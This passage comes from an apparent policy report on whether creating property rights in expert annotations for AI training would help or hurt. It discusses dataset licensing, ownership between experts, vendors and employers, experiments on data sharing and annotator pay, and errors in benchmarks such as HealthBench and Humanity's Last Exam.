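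For annotations, the most important way around a refusal is probably to use a substitute dataset. The 36 percent figure assumes that the group needs all 20 datasets. If any 18 would do, its chance of getting enough rises to about 92 percent. Substitution is realistic for ordinary preference labels, because a model learns much the same thing from one set of common medical questions as from another. It is less realistic for a rare disease, where a single hospital may have employed the only specialists who graded the answers.

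Owners could also license collectively, through one organization that sells a single licence to all 20 datasets and divides the income. In the early American aircraft industry, so many companies held patents on parts of a plane that the government arranged automatic cross-licensing during the First World War. A collective licence for annotations could face the same antitrust objections as a consortium of buyers, and the owner of the only cardiology data could refuse to join unless it was paid more.

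An owner who wants to share data can avoid negotiation by attaching a standard licence, a short public document that gives permission in advance to anyone who follows its terms. The MIT License, originally for software, allows almost any use if the user keeps the copyright and licence notice. Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY) requires credit, and its noncommercial version also rules out business use. One restrictive licence can limit the use of a merged collection. If a group merges 19 CC BY datasets with one noncommercial dataset, it can't offer the whole collection for business use.

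### Open preference data

Several of the most widely used alignment datasets already carry permissive licences. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 under the MIT License, with 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria from 262 physicians. Other researchers have since used it in ways that OpenAI didn't have to plan or approve, and they didn't have to recruit a similar group of physicians. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on part of it, and Borgohain and Mariathas studied why the physicians disagreed.

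Nvidia publishes a series of datasets called HelpSteer under CC BY. HelpSteer2, from 2024, has about 10,000 pairs of answers rated by human annotators. HelpSteer3-Preference, from 2025, has more than 40,000 comparisons, including questions on science and programming and questions in languages other than English. The Chinese company Skywork combined part of HelpSteer2 with several other open datasets to make a collection of about 80,000 pairs for training reward models. It later removed about 5,000 pairs that came from one of the other datasets and overlapped with a standard test. Because the source datasets were open, others could check for such overlap too.

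UltraFeedback, which researchers in China released in 2023 under the MIT License, has about 64,000 questions with four answers each, scored by OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of by experts. The software company Argilla found around 2,000 answers with the wrong overall score, apparently because a bug had turned scores of 1 into 10, and published a corrected version. The platform Hugging Face converted the scores into preference pairs and used them to train a chatbot called Zephyr. A developer that received the same file under a confidentiality agreement could have fixed the scores only for itself, and other users would have kept training on the errors.

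UltraFeedback's MIT License can't cancel OpenAI's ban on using GPT-4's output to build competing models, but that ban may not bind someone who downloads the dataset's GPT-4 scores without being OpenAI's customer. If OpenAI had a property right in the scores, everyone who downloaded them would need OpenAI's permission, regardless of the dataset's licence.

Under a property right, owners who wanted to keep sharing these datasets could do so by waiving the right or licensing it freely. The right would cause more trouble for datasets whose owners never said how others may use them.

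### Missing and wrong licences

In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and legal experts, published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70 percent of them, and over half of the licences they did give were wrong. The errors often made a dataset look more permissive than its creator intended. The auditors reduced the share with no known licence to about 30 percent by tracing datasets back to their original papers and web pages.

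Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this problem "legal opacity." A buyer can check a label's quality by reading it, but can't tell from the label whether the annotator's contract allowed its release. The buyer may still be unsure after investigating.

The audit covered many kinds of text data, so the rates for preference data may differ. If the same rates applied to the 20 collections in the university group's project, 14 would have no licence on the hosting site, and six would still have none after a careful search. Under American copyright law today, the group can use individual preference labels from all six. If a new right arose automatically whenever someone created a label, the group would have to find six unknown owners or drop the data. Some of those owners wouldn't object, and others may have forgotten the dataset exists.

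A right that required registration would largely avoid this problem. A vendor that wanted to sell its labels would register them, but a student who posted a dataset and moved on would not, so the student's labels would remain free to use.

The second large audit from the same group, published in late 2024, covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences themselves, but over 80 percent of the content in widely used datasets came from sources with noncommercial restrictions. So dataset labels may have improved faster than the underlying permissions. Another study by the group found that in 2023 and 2024 many websites began to forbid AI companies from collecting their text. These restrictions mostly affect text for general training, but they can also affect the questions and reference answers in a preference dataset.

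The risk that an automatic right would lock up data is easy to exaggerate. Europe's database right is also automatic, and the European Commission found no serious lock-up under it, though that right mostly doesn't cover new judgments such as grades assigned by physicians.

### Who would lose access first

Large AI laboratories would probably lose the least. They can buy licences, pay lawyers to check where a dataset came from, and commission replacements for anything they can't use. They are also the most attractive targets for a lawsuit, so they might stop using unlicensed public data before anyone else. That would cost them some money, but they would still have annotations.

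Small developers are in the worst position. A start-up that wants to build a chatbot for diabetes patients can't rely on noncommercial licences or research exceptions, and a $250,000 licence may be more than it can afford. If it plans to compete with the owner, the owner may refuse to license the data, as Westlaw did with Ross. Small developers also depend more on open data, since they can't commission 2,000 rubrics whenever they need them.

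Academics usually have more protection. Many licences and some laws make exceptions for research, and owners often give universities a discount. Celera charged laboratories thousands of dollars and drug companies millions. But 20 licences at Celera's academic prices would cost $150,000 to $300,000, far more than a group with a $20,000 data budget could spend. Academics also publish their datasets, so they can't quietly ignore a right in annotations the way some biologists ignore patents. An owner might never notice a laboratory that trained on its labels in private, but could easily find one that posted a merged dataset.

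An owner may also refuse outside safety researchers for reasons other than money. Suppose a researcher wants to check whether a developer's physician annotators gave high ratings to answers that sound confident but leave out risks. The developer has little to gain from licensing the labels to her and might be embarrassed by the result. At present it can keep the labels secret, but it can't easily stop someone from studying them once they are public. A strong property right would let it demand that the researcher delete her copy, unless the law had an exception for research and criticism. Safety researchers employed by the large laboratories would keep their access, so independent checking is the work most likely to stop.

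This ordering is a judgment based on prices, licences and the gene studies. There seems to be no direct evidence of who loses access when the law on AI training data changes.

### When premise 6 holds

A property right blocks reuse only where people could otherwise have used the data. Secrecy already prevents the reuse of most commissioned annotations, and contracts restrict most uses of a vendor's catalog. A new right would therefore mainly reduce the reuse of public or leaked data, especially labels with no clear licence.

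The gain would come from datasets that several developers want but that vendors wouldn't make under existing law. Suppose that reusing existing annotations is worth a total of $10 million a year to everyone who does it. If a property right reduced this by 20 percent, the lower end of Williams's estimate for Celera, the loss would be $2 million a year. The cardiology dataset in the incentive argument would bring a net gain of $500,000, so the right would have to lead to four such datasets every year to break even. If the right had as little effect on reuse as Sampat and Williams found for gene patents, even one new dataset would be enough.

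The $10 million figure is invented, and the true one could be much larger or smaller, but the calculation shows why the design of the right matters. An automatic right covering every label would make it unclear whether a large body of open data could legally be reused, and would do so to encourage a fairly small class of new datasets. Premise 6 is therefore probably false for such a right. The premise is more plausible for a short-term right that vendors had to register for and that exempted existing public data, independent grading and noncommercial research.

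## Experts, vendors or employers as owners

A cardiologist treats patients at a hospital for ten years, then starts writing rubrics in the evenings for a vendor that licenses them to several developers. If lawmakers created a property right in the rubrics, they would have to choose its first owner, and the cardiologist, the vendor and the hospital could each claim it. Premise 4 is that higher returns lead producers to make more datasets, so it matters whether the returns go to someone who would respond by making more.

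### Three possible first owners

Giving the right first to the cardiologist who writes the rubrics would resemble copyright, which normally belongs first to the person who creates the work. Her time and judgment are the scarcest inputs, and if too few cardiologists want to write rubrics, the obvious remedy is to pay them more. But a file of 2,000 rubrics could have a hundred authors, and a developer would need permission from every author who hadn't transferred their rights.

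A right that initially belongs to the investor would resemble the European database right, which belongs to whoever takes the initiative and the risk. The vendor would be the first owner of ready-made datasets, and the developer would usually be the first owner of commissioned ones. Anyone who wanted the whole dataset could then deal with one owner. Experts who annotate the data, such as cardiologists, would receive only a fee, as they usually do now.

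A hospital could argue that it paid for much of a doctor's experience. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes how employers' AI tools absorb what workers know. A worker's judgments stay in prompts, worked examples and logs after she leaves, even if nobody trains a model on them. The paper regards the result as jointly produced, because it combines her expertise with the organization's data and work that the employer funded. This description fits fairly well with a hospital whose doctors correct draft replies all day.

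The argument for employer ownership is much weaker when a cardiologist writes rubrics at home for someone else. She may have learned cardiology at three hospitals and a university, and each could claim a share. A hospital that took a share would be paid for training it gave her years ago, mainly so that she could treat its patients. A hospital with a veto could also forbid her to annotate, which would reduce the supply of annotations.

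Employers may also overlook the value of such a right. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organization, found that most British firms don't realize their contracts let AI suppliers take their workforce's knowledge. A hospital that signs such a contract without reading it would probably give up a new property right too.

### Assignment and royalties

If the right started with the cardiologist, an assignment clause like Claru AI's would probably pass it to the vendor at once.

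A cardiologist who transfers her right to the vendor might still gain from it. Suppose the right adds $20 to what the vendor expects to earn from each rubric. If vendors are competing hard for cardiologists, her fee could rise from $150 toward $170, but if there are plenty of spare cardiologists, it will stay at $150. The same would happen if the law gave the right to the vendor from the start, because the vendor would expect the same extra $20 and face the same competition. When people can easily sell a right, who owns it first has little effect on how much they produce.

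Lawmakers could instead give the expert a right to payment that she cannot sell or waive. European law already does this for visual artists, who receive a percentage when a dealer or auction house resells their work, starting at 4 percent and capped at €12,500 per sale. Under a related German rule, an employer may claim an invention that an employee makes in her job but must pay her reasonable compensation, and she can't waive her right to that compensation in advance. Neither rule lets the creator block a later sale, so a similar rule for annotations would not let each of a hundred experts who contributed to a file of rubrics block its sale.

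The cardiology dataset costs $1 million for 10,000 grades and earns $1.25 million from five licences. A 10 percent royalty would give the physicians another $125,000, or $12.50 a grade on top of their $100, and cut the vendor's profit from $250,000 to $125,000. With the royalty, a vendor that expected to sell only four licences would lose $100,000 instead of breaking even, so it wouldn't make the dataset.

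The vendor could respond by cutting the fee to $87.50. The physicians would then earn $100 a grade only if all five licences sold, and $95 if three did. They would take on part of the vendor's risk for no extra pay on average. Some physicians might like to bet on a dataset they believe in, but most would probably prefer a guaranteed $100.

The royalty also pays nothing on commissioned datasets that the buyer never resells, which make up most of the market. Each person's share of a large project is small. If OpenAI had sold HealthBench once for $1 million instead of giving it away, a 10 percent royalty would have averaged about $380 for each of its 262 physicians.

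Karya, an Indian nonprofit that grew out of a Microsoft research project, is the best-known attempt to give data workers continuing payments. It pays people, many of them in villages, to record speech and label text in Indian languages, and it promises them the proceeds when it resells the data. In 2023 it paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. By the middle of that year it had paid about $800,000 to some 30,000 people, an average of about $27 each.

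These payments were wages. Karya doesn't seem to have published how much its workers have received from resales, or whether the promise of royalties brought in more people or better recordings. The high hourly rate alone would explain why people want the work. Most of its workers are also not experts in this report's sense, and a cardiologist may care much less than they do about a few dollars of later income.

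A royalty on licence fees is at least easy to run, because the vendor knows who wrote each rubric, but a royalty on a chatbot's income would be much harder. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study that involved teaching experts, found that expertise becomes difficult to trace or attribute once a team turns it into data. The study recommends that consent forms state whether a team will use experts' contributions for training, evaluation or deployment, which is a more modest measure than ownership.

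### What workers do when they learn about training

Telling people that their data will train AI may make them less willing to share it. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) tested this on ordinary employees. American employers routinely record their employees' calls, messages and screens, and can use the recordings to train systems that do some of the same work.

The experiment recruited 1,039 full-time American workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Each watched a video of about two minutes on what AI can do at work. For example, the control group's video said that AI can prepare a consultant's slides, while the other group's said that AI can learn to do this by studying how a particular consultant works. The table shows how the two groups answered afterwards.

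| Response | Control group | Told about training |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Unwilling to record a demonstration | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Unwilling to accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Refused to let the researchers train AI on their survey answers | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Average price asked for a 100-minute survey to train AI | $49 | $63 |

Only the first of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The average percentage unwilling to share with an employer, across five kinds of material including old emails and AI prompts, also rose significantly, from 12.8 to 17.2 percent. The higher asking price could easily be due to chance.

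The prices in the table come from participants who were not told about competition. Other participants read one more sentence, which said that the researchers might use someone else's data if the participant's price was too high. Their average price was about $37 in the control group and $42 in the informed group. Among informed workers, this reminder of competition was associated with a price about a third lower than the one in the table, which is relevant to whether individuals could bargain well over their own data.

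Nearly all of this evidence comes from what people said they would do. A newer version of the paper, from March 2026, has stronger evidence. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a study of 971 Prolific workers who could earn a $10 bonus by sharing their past survey data. Forty-one percent of those who had learned that AI systems can train on such data refused, compared with 25 percent of the control group. The informed workers were also less willing to take future surveys at their existing wage.

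Ten dollars matters to someone who takes surveys for money, yet a quarter of the control group turned down the bonus. In the earlier version, only about one in twenty refused to share their answers, even though they were offered no payment for them. The refusal rate evidently depends a lot on what the researchers ask for and how they ask. The 16-point gap between the two randomly chosen groups is more trustworthy than either group's percentage alone.

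Cullen and colleagues also asked the informed group in the earlier experiment about three policies: a ban on using work data to develop AI, a right for each worker to sell her own data, and a right for workers to sell their data as a group. The individual right was the most popular, with about 70 percent support according to the text of the 2025 draft but 64 percent in the accompanying chart. In the chart, the other two policies each had 46 percent support, and twice as many respondents opposed group ownership as opposed a ban.

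This support was not very intense. About 69 percent of those asked would neither give up any pay for the individual right nor need extra pay to accept it. On average they valued it at 2.1 percent of salary, or about $1,850 a year at the sample's average salary of $86,500.

### Why the results may not carry over to annotators

A physician who writes rubrics for a vendor already knows what they are for. Futurism quotes Katie Williams, a video editor who had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months, as saying, "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday," but she kept working. An annotator can also decline a project, unlike an employee whose calls the company records anyway.

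However, experts who dislike the idea of training AI may never apply to a vendor, so counting only current annotators would understate how many object. If some of the best cardiologists stay away for this reason, ownership might attract a few of them. The experiment doesn't show how many, because it varied what workers knew and gave nobody ownership. To test premise 4, researchers would need to offer some physicians a fee and others the same fee plus a right over later uses of their annotations, then compare how many in each group accepted and how much they wrote.

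The sample was also a poor match for expert annotators. Managers were the largest occupational group, followed by people in computing and mathematics. About 6 percent worked in health care and 1 percent in law.

The result probably does apply to by-product data. If doctors who correct a model's draft replies to patients learn that their hospital plans to license the corrections, they could fix errors without explaining them or write replies outside the system. According to CIRHR's *Labor as Capital*, the abstract for a March 2026 seminar on the paper, workers believe they have substantial flexibility over how much knowledge they share.

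### How one worker's data weakens another

The paper's mathematical model explains why workers withhold knowledge and why the policy they like best may hurt them. It has one firm, several workers and two periods. In the first period, workers decide how much of their knowledge to reveal on the job, and the firm trains an AI system on the records. In the second, each worker bargains over pay again, and the AI can do some of the work if she leaves. The firm can't promise second-period wages in advance, and it can't write a contract for particular pieces of knowledge because it doesn't yet know what the workers know.

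Suppose a worker produces 100 in each period and gets half of what the firm gains by employing her. Without AI, her wage is 50. If an AI trained on records of her work could produce 60 in her place, the firm gains only 40 by keeping her, so her second-period wage falls to 20. She expects this, so she hides some of what she knows, which lowers production in the first period and makes the AI worse in the second. In the extreme case where workers can hide everything without penalty, they contribute nothing in the first period, and both they and the firm are worse off than they would be without AI.

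Individual ownership lets a worker take her data with her if she and the firm can't agree. Revealing more no longer weakens her bargaining position, so she stops hiding what she knows. But her colleagues' data remains in the AI. If there are at least three equally skilled workers, and training the AI on any one worker's records works as well as training it on everyone's, removing hers doesn't make the AI worse. The firm can still produce 60 without her and pays her 20. Cullen and colleagues prove that in this case every worker is worse off than without AI, however large a share of the gain she can bargain for.

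Under collective ownership, the workers bargain as one group, and if talks fail, the firm loses all the workers and all their data. The table shows each worker's second-period pay under these assumptions, for a weaker AI that can produce 60 in a worker's place and a stronger one that can produce 120.

| Arrangement | AI produces 60 | AI produces 120 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 |
| Individual ownership | 20 | 0 |
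| Collective ownership | 50 | 60 |

Individual and collective ownership lead to the same production here, since nobody hides anything under either. The difference is in who gets the money.

A simpler case shows the same problem with data alone. One expert's annotations are worth 80 to a developer, and two experts' are worth 100 because the second set mostly repeats the first, so each expert adds only 20 to what the other supplies. If they bargain separately and each gets half of what she adds, each receives 10 and the developer keeps 80. If they bargain together and get half of the total value, they receive 50 between them.

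Lower pay can also reduce the supply, which the simple case leaves out. Suppose each set takes 15 worth of an expert's time, and the experts bargain only after the work is done. If both expect to receive 10, each would lose money by working, so one will stay out. The other sells her annotations alone for half of 80, or 40. The developer goes without the second set, although it would have added 20 in value and cost 15 to produce. With a joint agreement for 25 each, both experts would do the work.

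But an annotator who negotiates her fee before she starts can refuse 10, and the developer would have to offer at least 15 to get the second set. Most vendors agree on fees before work starts, so the supply problem is smaller for commissioned annotations than for data that already exists. Customers can also reject poor rubrics, so unlike the firm in the model, they have some control over how much knowledge an annotator reveals.

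The model also assumes that workers' data are substitutes, which fits several physicians grading common questions about insulin. But if one expert knows how a rare disease affects the heart and another knows how it affects pregnancy, their annotations might be worth 10 each alone and 100 together. Each expert then adds 90 to the value of the other's work. If they bargain separately, each gets half of that, or 45, for a total of 90. If they bargain together, they get only 50. Separate bargaining is a problem for the developer in this case, because either expert can spoil the whole project by refusing, much like the owners of the 20 datasets.

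### Collective bargaining over data

Actors have bargained collectively over AI without a new property right. Their American union went on strike in 2023. Ajunwa, a legal scholar who writes about workers' "captured capital," describes the union's demands that studios not use AI to capture actors' work. Cullen and colleagues report that the resulting contract barred studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent.

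Annotators would find it harder than actors do to bargain as a group. A studio needs particular actors whom audiences know, but a developer that can't agree with one group of cardiologists can hire others. Suppose the two experts in the simple case form a group, and the developer can buy a third expert's data, worth 80, elsewhere. If all three sets together are still worth only 100, the group adds 20 and its members get 10 between them, less than the 20 they would have shared in the simple case by bargaining separately. A group needs to include most of the available experts to gain much, and it would still face competition from language models that write rubrics, which it can't recruit.

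American antitrust law is another obstacle. It protects employees who bargain through a union, but independent contractors who agree on prices can be accused of price-fixing. Most annotators are classified as contractors, so the lawsuits claiming that Scale AI and Surge AI misclassified their workers could affect annotators' bargaining power more than a property right would.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues for intermediaries that would bargain over data for many people at once. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary with a similar role for creative work. Either intermediary would have to divide the money among its members. An expert whose difficult cases are worth ten times as much as a colleague's routine ones may not accept an equal share, and could leave the group if she can sell on her own. Jones and Tonetti's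 argument for consumer ownership concerns getting data used more widely and offers little guidance on how workers should split the proceeds.

Groups that organize data workers tend to ask for better working conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the communications union CWA, covers low wages, unpaid training, sudden loss of access to work, and worry about automating jobs. In *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response*, McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026) argue for stronger labor laws and more power for workers whose movements companies record to train robots. These measures would cover commissioned work, which would earn nothing from a resale royalty.

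### Old documents and the skill behind them

Mercor's offers to buy work from people's earlier jobs raise the question of what an expert owns after leaving an employer. Gizmodo's *AI Training Data Giant Mercor Is Reportedly Looking to Buy the Work* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company asked visual effects artists for production files, including physics scenes with camera data and motion tracking. Mercor told the newspaper that it "does not buy intellectual property," but some of its messages used the phrase "looking to purchase."

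*Mercor Wants to Buy Your Old Work to Train AI* reports the company's position that professional know-how belongs to the individual and that Mercor has strict protocols to keep confidential information out of training data. The claim about know-how is largely right. A banker who learned to value companies at one bank may use the skill at another, or write a new exercise about it for Mercor. But a spreadsheet she built for a client usually belongs to the bank, because American copyright law treats work that employees create in their jobs as the employer's. The spreadsheet may also contain the client's secrets.

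A cardiologist could write a new rubric about insulin from what she has learned, but she could not sell her hospital's treatment protocol or its patients' messages. If she sold the protocol anyway, the hospital could sue the vendor for copying its text, even if the vendor believed she owned it. The vendor would be safer buying from the hospital, if the hospital had permission to share any patient information.

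Giving experts a right in their judgments would not change who owns these documents unless lawmakers also took existing rights away from employers. If employers were given a right in experts' know-how, the effect would be close to a permanent ban on those experts working for competitors.

The incentive argument also applies poorly to old work because that work, like Chegg's library, already exists. Clearer ownership might still lead to more licensing, since vendors hesitate to buy files that a studio may reclaim.

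### Premise 4 for experts and for investors

Premise 4 is more plausible for vendors that invest in ready-made datasets than for experts. Such a vendor must decide whether to hire 100 cardiologists before it has a customer, so a right that makes later sales safer could change its decision. A cardiologist decides whether an evening of annotation pays better than an extra clinic, and a right she signs away on the first day affects that decision only through her fee. A vendor short of cardiologists can already raise the fee without such a right.

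A royalty that the expert couldn't sign away would go directly to her, but only when someone resells her data. Even then, she would gain the extra $12.50 a grade in the earlier example only if the vendor didn't cut her fee to compensate. The promise of a royalty might matter more to experts who distrust AI companies than you would expect from the amount of money, since some of the Prolific workers gave up $10 to keep control of their data. Nobody seems to have tested this with physicians or lawyers.

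Higher pay for experts also makes datasets more expensive. Five developers would together pay at most $1.5 million for the 10,000 cardiology grades. If a group of cardiologists raised its fee from $100 to $150 per grade, the grades would cost the full $1.5 million. More cardiologists would want the work at $160, but no vendor could afford to order it.

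## Whether stronger rights would produce better judgments

If the vendor of the 10,000 cardiology grades had another $200,000 to spend, it could buy 2,000 more grades at $100 each or pay a second cardiologist to recheck the 2,000 hardest cases. Buyers can easily see that a dataset has 12,000 grades instead of 10,000, but not that it has 300 fewer mistakes. The vendor will therefore buy more grades unless it expects buyers to discover the mistakes.

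Premise 5 of the incentive argument is that the added data would be high-quality. A property right would protect wrong grades as fully as correct ones, because courts would not require a cardiologist to check a grade before the vendor could sue a copier. The effect on quality therefore depends on what buyers pay for. A right would make accuracy more profitable if they pay more for accurate data, or volume more profitable if they pay by the item.

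### Late errors and long-term sellers

Buyers can test samples before a purchase, but they discover many errors only later, if at all. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) that developers mix data from many human and AI sources before training. If the finished chatbot gives bad advice about heart failure, its developer can't easily trace the problem to one physician's labels. Careless labels are also hard to spot by reading them. A photograph of a cat has a correct label, but two careful physicians can prefer different answers, so an unusual choice may reflect either laziness or insight.

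The best argument for premise 5 is that a producer who can resell a dataset for years has a reason to maintain it. Suppose a new guideline makes 1,000 of the cardiology grades out of date, and regrading them costs $100,000. A vendor that made the grades to order has no reason to fix them unless the customer pays again, but one that hopes to sell two more licences at $250,000 each probably will. It will also worry that customers who find old errors will avoid its other datasets. A property right would encourage maintenance by making those later sales safer.

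A vendor that keeps its annotations up to date already has some protection without a special right, because someone with a leaked copy of the old file doesn't have the new grades and the vendor can still sell them. If models improve quickly, there may also be only a short resale period for a right to protect. An owner that cares about its reputation might even use a right to suppress corrections. Argilla could publish a repaired version of UltraFeedback because the licence allowed it, but an owner with an exclusive right could have refused permission.

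### Experiments on pay and accuracy

If a right did raise vendors' income, they might pass some of it on to experts, so it matters whether better pay brings better work. Mason and Watts (2009) tested this in two experiments on Mechanical Turk. In one, according to a Pennsylvania Gazette report on a talk by Watts, people sorted shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, into the right order, which is difficult when traffic is slow. Mason and Watts randomly assigned workers to one of three pay levels, and those on higher pay did more work but were no more accurate.

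Mason and Watts explain this by anchoring. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. The method of payment did matter. Workers paid for completing a quota did better work for less money than workers paid for each piece. A vendor could switch to quotas now without earning any more.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that money can improve quality, but only for some kinds of work. In their main experiment, 1,000 workers looked for 20 spelling mistakes in an article for a base payment of 50 cents. Some were also promised $1 if they found at least 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Paying the extra dollar unconditionally worked equally well but cost $1.50 per worker, compared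 with $0.97 with the conditional bonus.

The same researchers tried accuracy bonuses on three other tasks.

| Task | Effect of an accuracy bonus |
|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 1.3 more found, out of 20 |
| Spotting differences between pictures | More correct answers |
| Reading handwriting | No clear effect; workers already got 95.2% of words right |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No clear effect, although workers got only 75.4% of words right |

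People who spent longer did better in the first two tasks but not in the last two. Ho and colleagues suggest that the transcribers had reached the limit of their ability, and a dollar doesn't help anyone understand an unfamiliar accent. Similarly, a physician might catch more omissions in a long answer if she were paid to read it twice, but a bonus wouldn't give her knowledge she lacks, such as how a rare heart disease behaves in pregnancy.

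Fear of rejection also seems to have improved workers' results. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. This fear may explain the conflict with Mason and Watts, because a larger payment gives workers more to lose if they are unsure how good their work must be to get paid. Annotation vendors already use this incentive, because they can reject poor work.

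Clear instructions may improve accuracy more than bonuses do. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) gave 307 annotators an image-labeling task with precise rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard. Everyone earned £4.50, and half the groups could earn another £3 for accuracy. Accuracy was 14 percent higher under precise rules than under the standard, but only 3 percent higher with the bonus. The group with both precise rules and the bonus got about 87 percent of labels right, but took 32 percent longer per image than the fastest group.

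Clearer guidelines can help experts only so much, because a guideline precise enough to settle every medical case would leave little for a physician to do. But many cases are easier to settle, and a vendor that explains how to grade an answer that omits side effects may gain more accuracy than one that raises pay by two-thirds.

Other results suggest modest gains. In *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people answer test questions with and without AI, accuracy was 3 percentage points higher in a pilot that paid a small bonus per correct answer than in one that did not. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of how people make decisions with AI, warns that large bonuses may not improve work and that a bonus has to reward what the researchers want.

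That warning applies to the common practice of paying for quality by rewarding agreement. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarizes an experiment by Horton, Chen and Shaw that compared many ways of motivating online workers. One of the two most effective was a penalty for disagreeing with other workers, which raised the average score of 2.08 correct answers by almost half an answer. But a cardiologist who is the first to notice a guideline is out of date would lose money under this scheme.

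### Whether money can make work worse

Santy and colleagues go further and argue that relying on pay can reduce quality. They cite an experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Children promised a reward for drawing later drew less in their free time than those who got no reward or an unexpected one, and their pictures were rated slightly lower. On this view, payment makes an enjoyable activity feel like a job. Platforms then raise pay and tighten control to maintain quality, and workers respond with shortcuts such as having a chatbot write their answers.

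This objection to a property right is weaker than it may seem. Physicians who annotate for vendors are already paid, so a right would not introduce money into unpaid work. Laux and colleagues also note that reviews of the research agree that pay improves performance on dull work but disagree about interesting work. Expert annotation includes both, since writing a rubric for a puzzling case may be absorbing, but the fortieth question about insulin is probably dull.

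The larger problem is that none of these workers were chosen for their expertise, and most of the tasks took minutes. The experiments also mostly compared people who had already agreed to take part, so they show whether more money makes the same person work better, but not whether it attracts better people. A vendor that offers $400 an hour instead of $150 might recruit a leading specialist who would ignore the lower offer. Recruiting better experts is the most plausible way for higher returns to improve expert data, but no experiment seems to have tested this with physicians or lawyers.

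### Hidden test questions

A vendor can check effort by mixing in "golden questions" whose answers it already knows, and paying a bonus to annotators who do well on them. Liu and colleagues work out what makes a good golden question. In one version of their model, an annotator pays attention to a share θ of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. If a careful annotator would choose answer A with probability p, the chance that this annotator chooses A is

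$$P(A) = \theta p + \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

Suppose a physician judges carefully 80 percent of the time and guesses at random otherwise. She will choose A 90 percent of the time on pairs where every careful physician would choose A, so a few dozen such pairs will probably expose her. But if careful physicians split evenly on a pair, she also chooses A 50 percent of the time, and the vendor can't tell whether she was careful. Golden questions therefore need answers that are nearly certain. They also have to look like ordinary questions, or annotators will be careful only on the golden ones.

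In an experiment on Prolific, golden questions revealed annotators' behavior better than the usual survey checks, which tell people to click a particular answer. In the model, the buyer's loss from not seeing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, so going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the loss by only a little more than half. Because the answers to golden questions have to be nearly certain, they can show whether a cardiologist is paying attention but can't test her judgment on the difficult cases for which the buyer hired her.

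### Why HealthBench's physicians disagreed

HealthBench suggests that buyers can do little to improve consistency by choosing better experts. Its 186 graders, who usually worked two to a case, disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians whose grading was unusual, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

They also did not find that physicians disagreed less when grading in their own specialty, but they could have missed an effect because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. Disagreement also varied by subject, with physicians split on 30 percent of cases about whether a chatbot should ask for more information and 19 percent of cases about how it should express uncertainty.

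The physicians' medical judgment raised their overall agreement to 77.5 percent, only roughly 13 points above chance. They decided that the answer met the criterion about 77 percent of the time, and two graders who gave that verdict at random at that rate would agree on about 65 percent of cases (0.77² + 0.23²).

Physicians also disagree on tasks that don't involve chatbots. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists agreed on 75 percent of breast biopsies but only 48 percent of borderline ones. Physicians disagree more often when a question lacks context, so a vendor could reduce disagreement slightly by adding the patient's age or medication. Missing context explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation came from the particular combination of question, answer and criterion, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

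OpenAI paid for this work in advance and then gave it away, so the prospect of licence fees can't explain its quality. The money went towards many physicians, a shared set of criteria and repeated grading. A property right could help another producer pay for the same things, but that producer could still choose to spend the money on more questions rather than on a second grader.

### The errors in Humanity's Last Exam

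The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Its contributors wrote questions and answers instead of judging a model's replies, but it is a useful case because the organizers offered experts large rewards and outsiders later checked the results.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Normally, a question went to review only if every leading model the organizers tried got it wrong, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts met that standard. Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose among these questions, but they didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more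 than five minutes.

Accepting only questions that the models got wrong attracted hard questions, but it also favored those with wrong official answers. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and models correctly solve 80 percent of the others. The organizers keep the 190 sound questions that the models missed. They also keep nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The error rate rises from 5 percent among the submissions to about 21 percent among the questions kept.

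In 2025 the research company FutureHouse reported that about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published evidence. For example, the official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and the element may not be a gas. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would miss.

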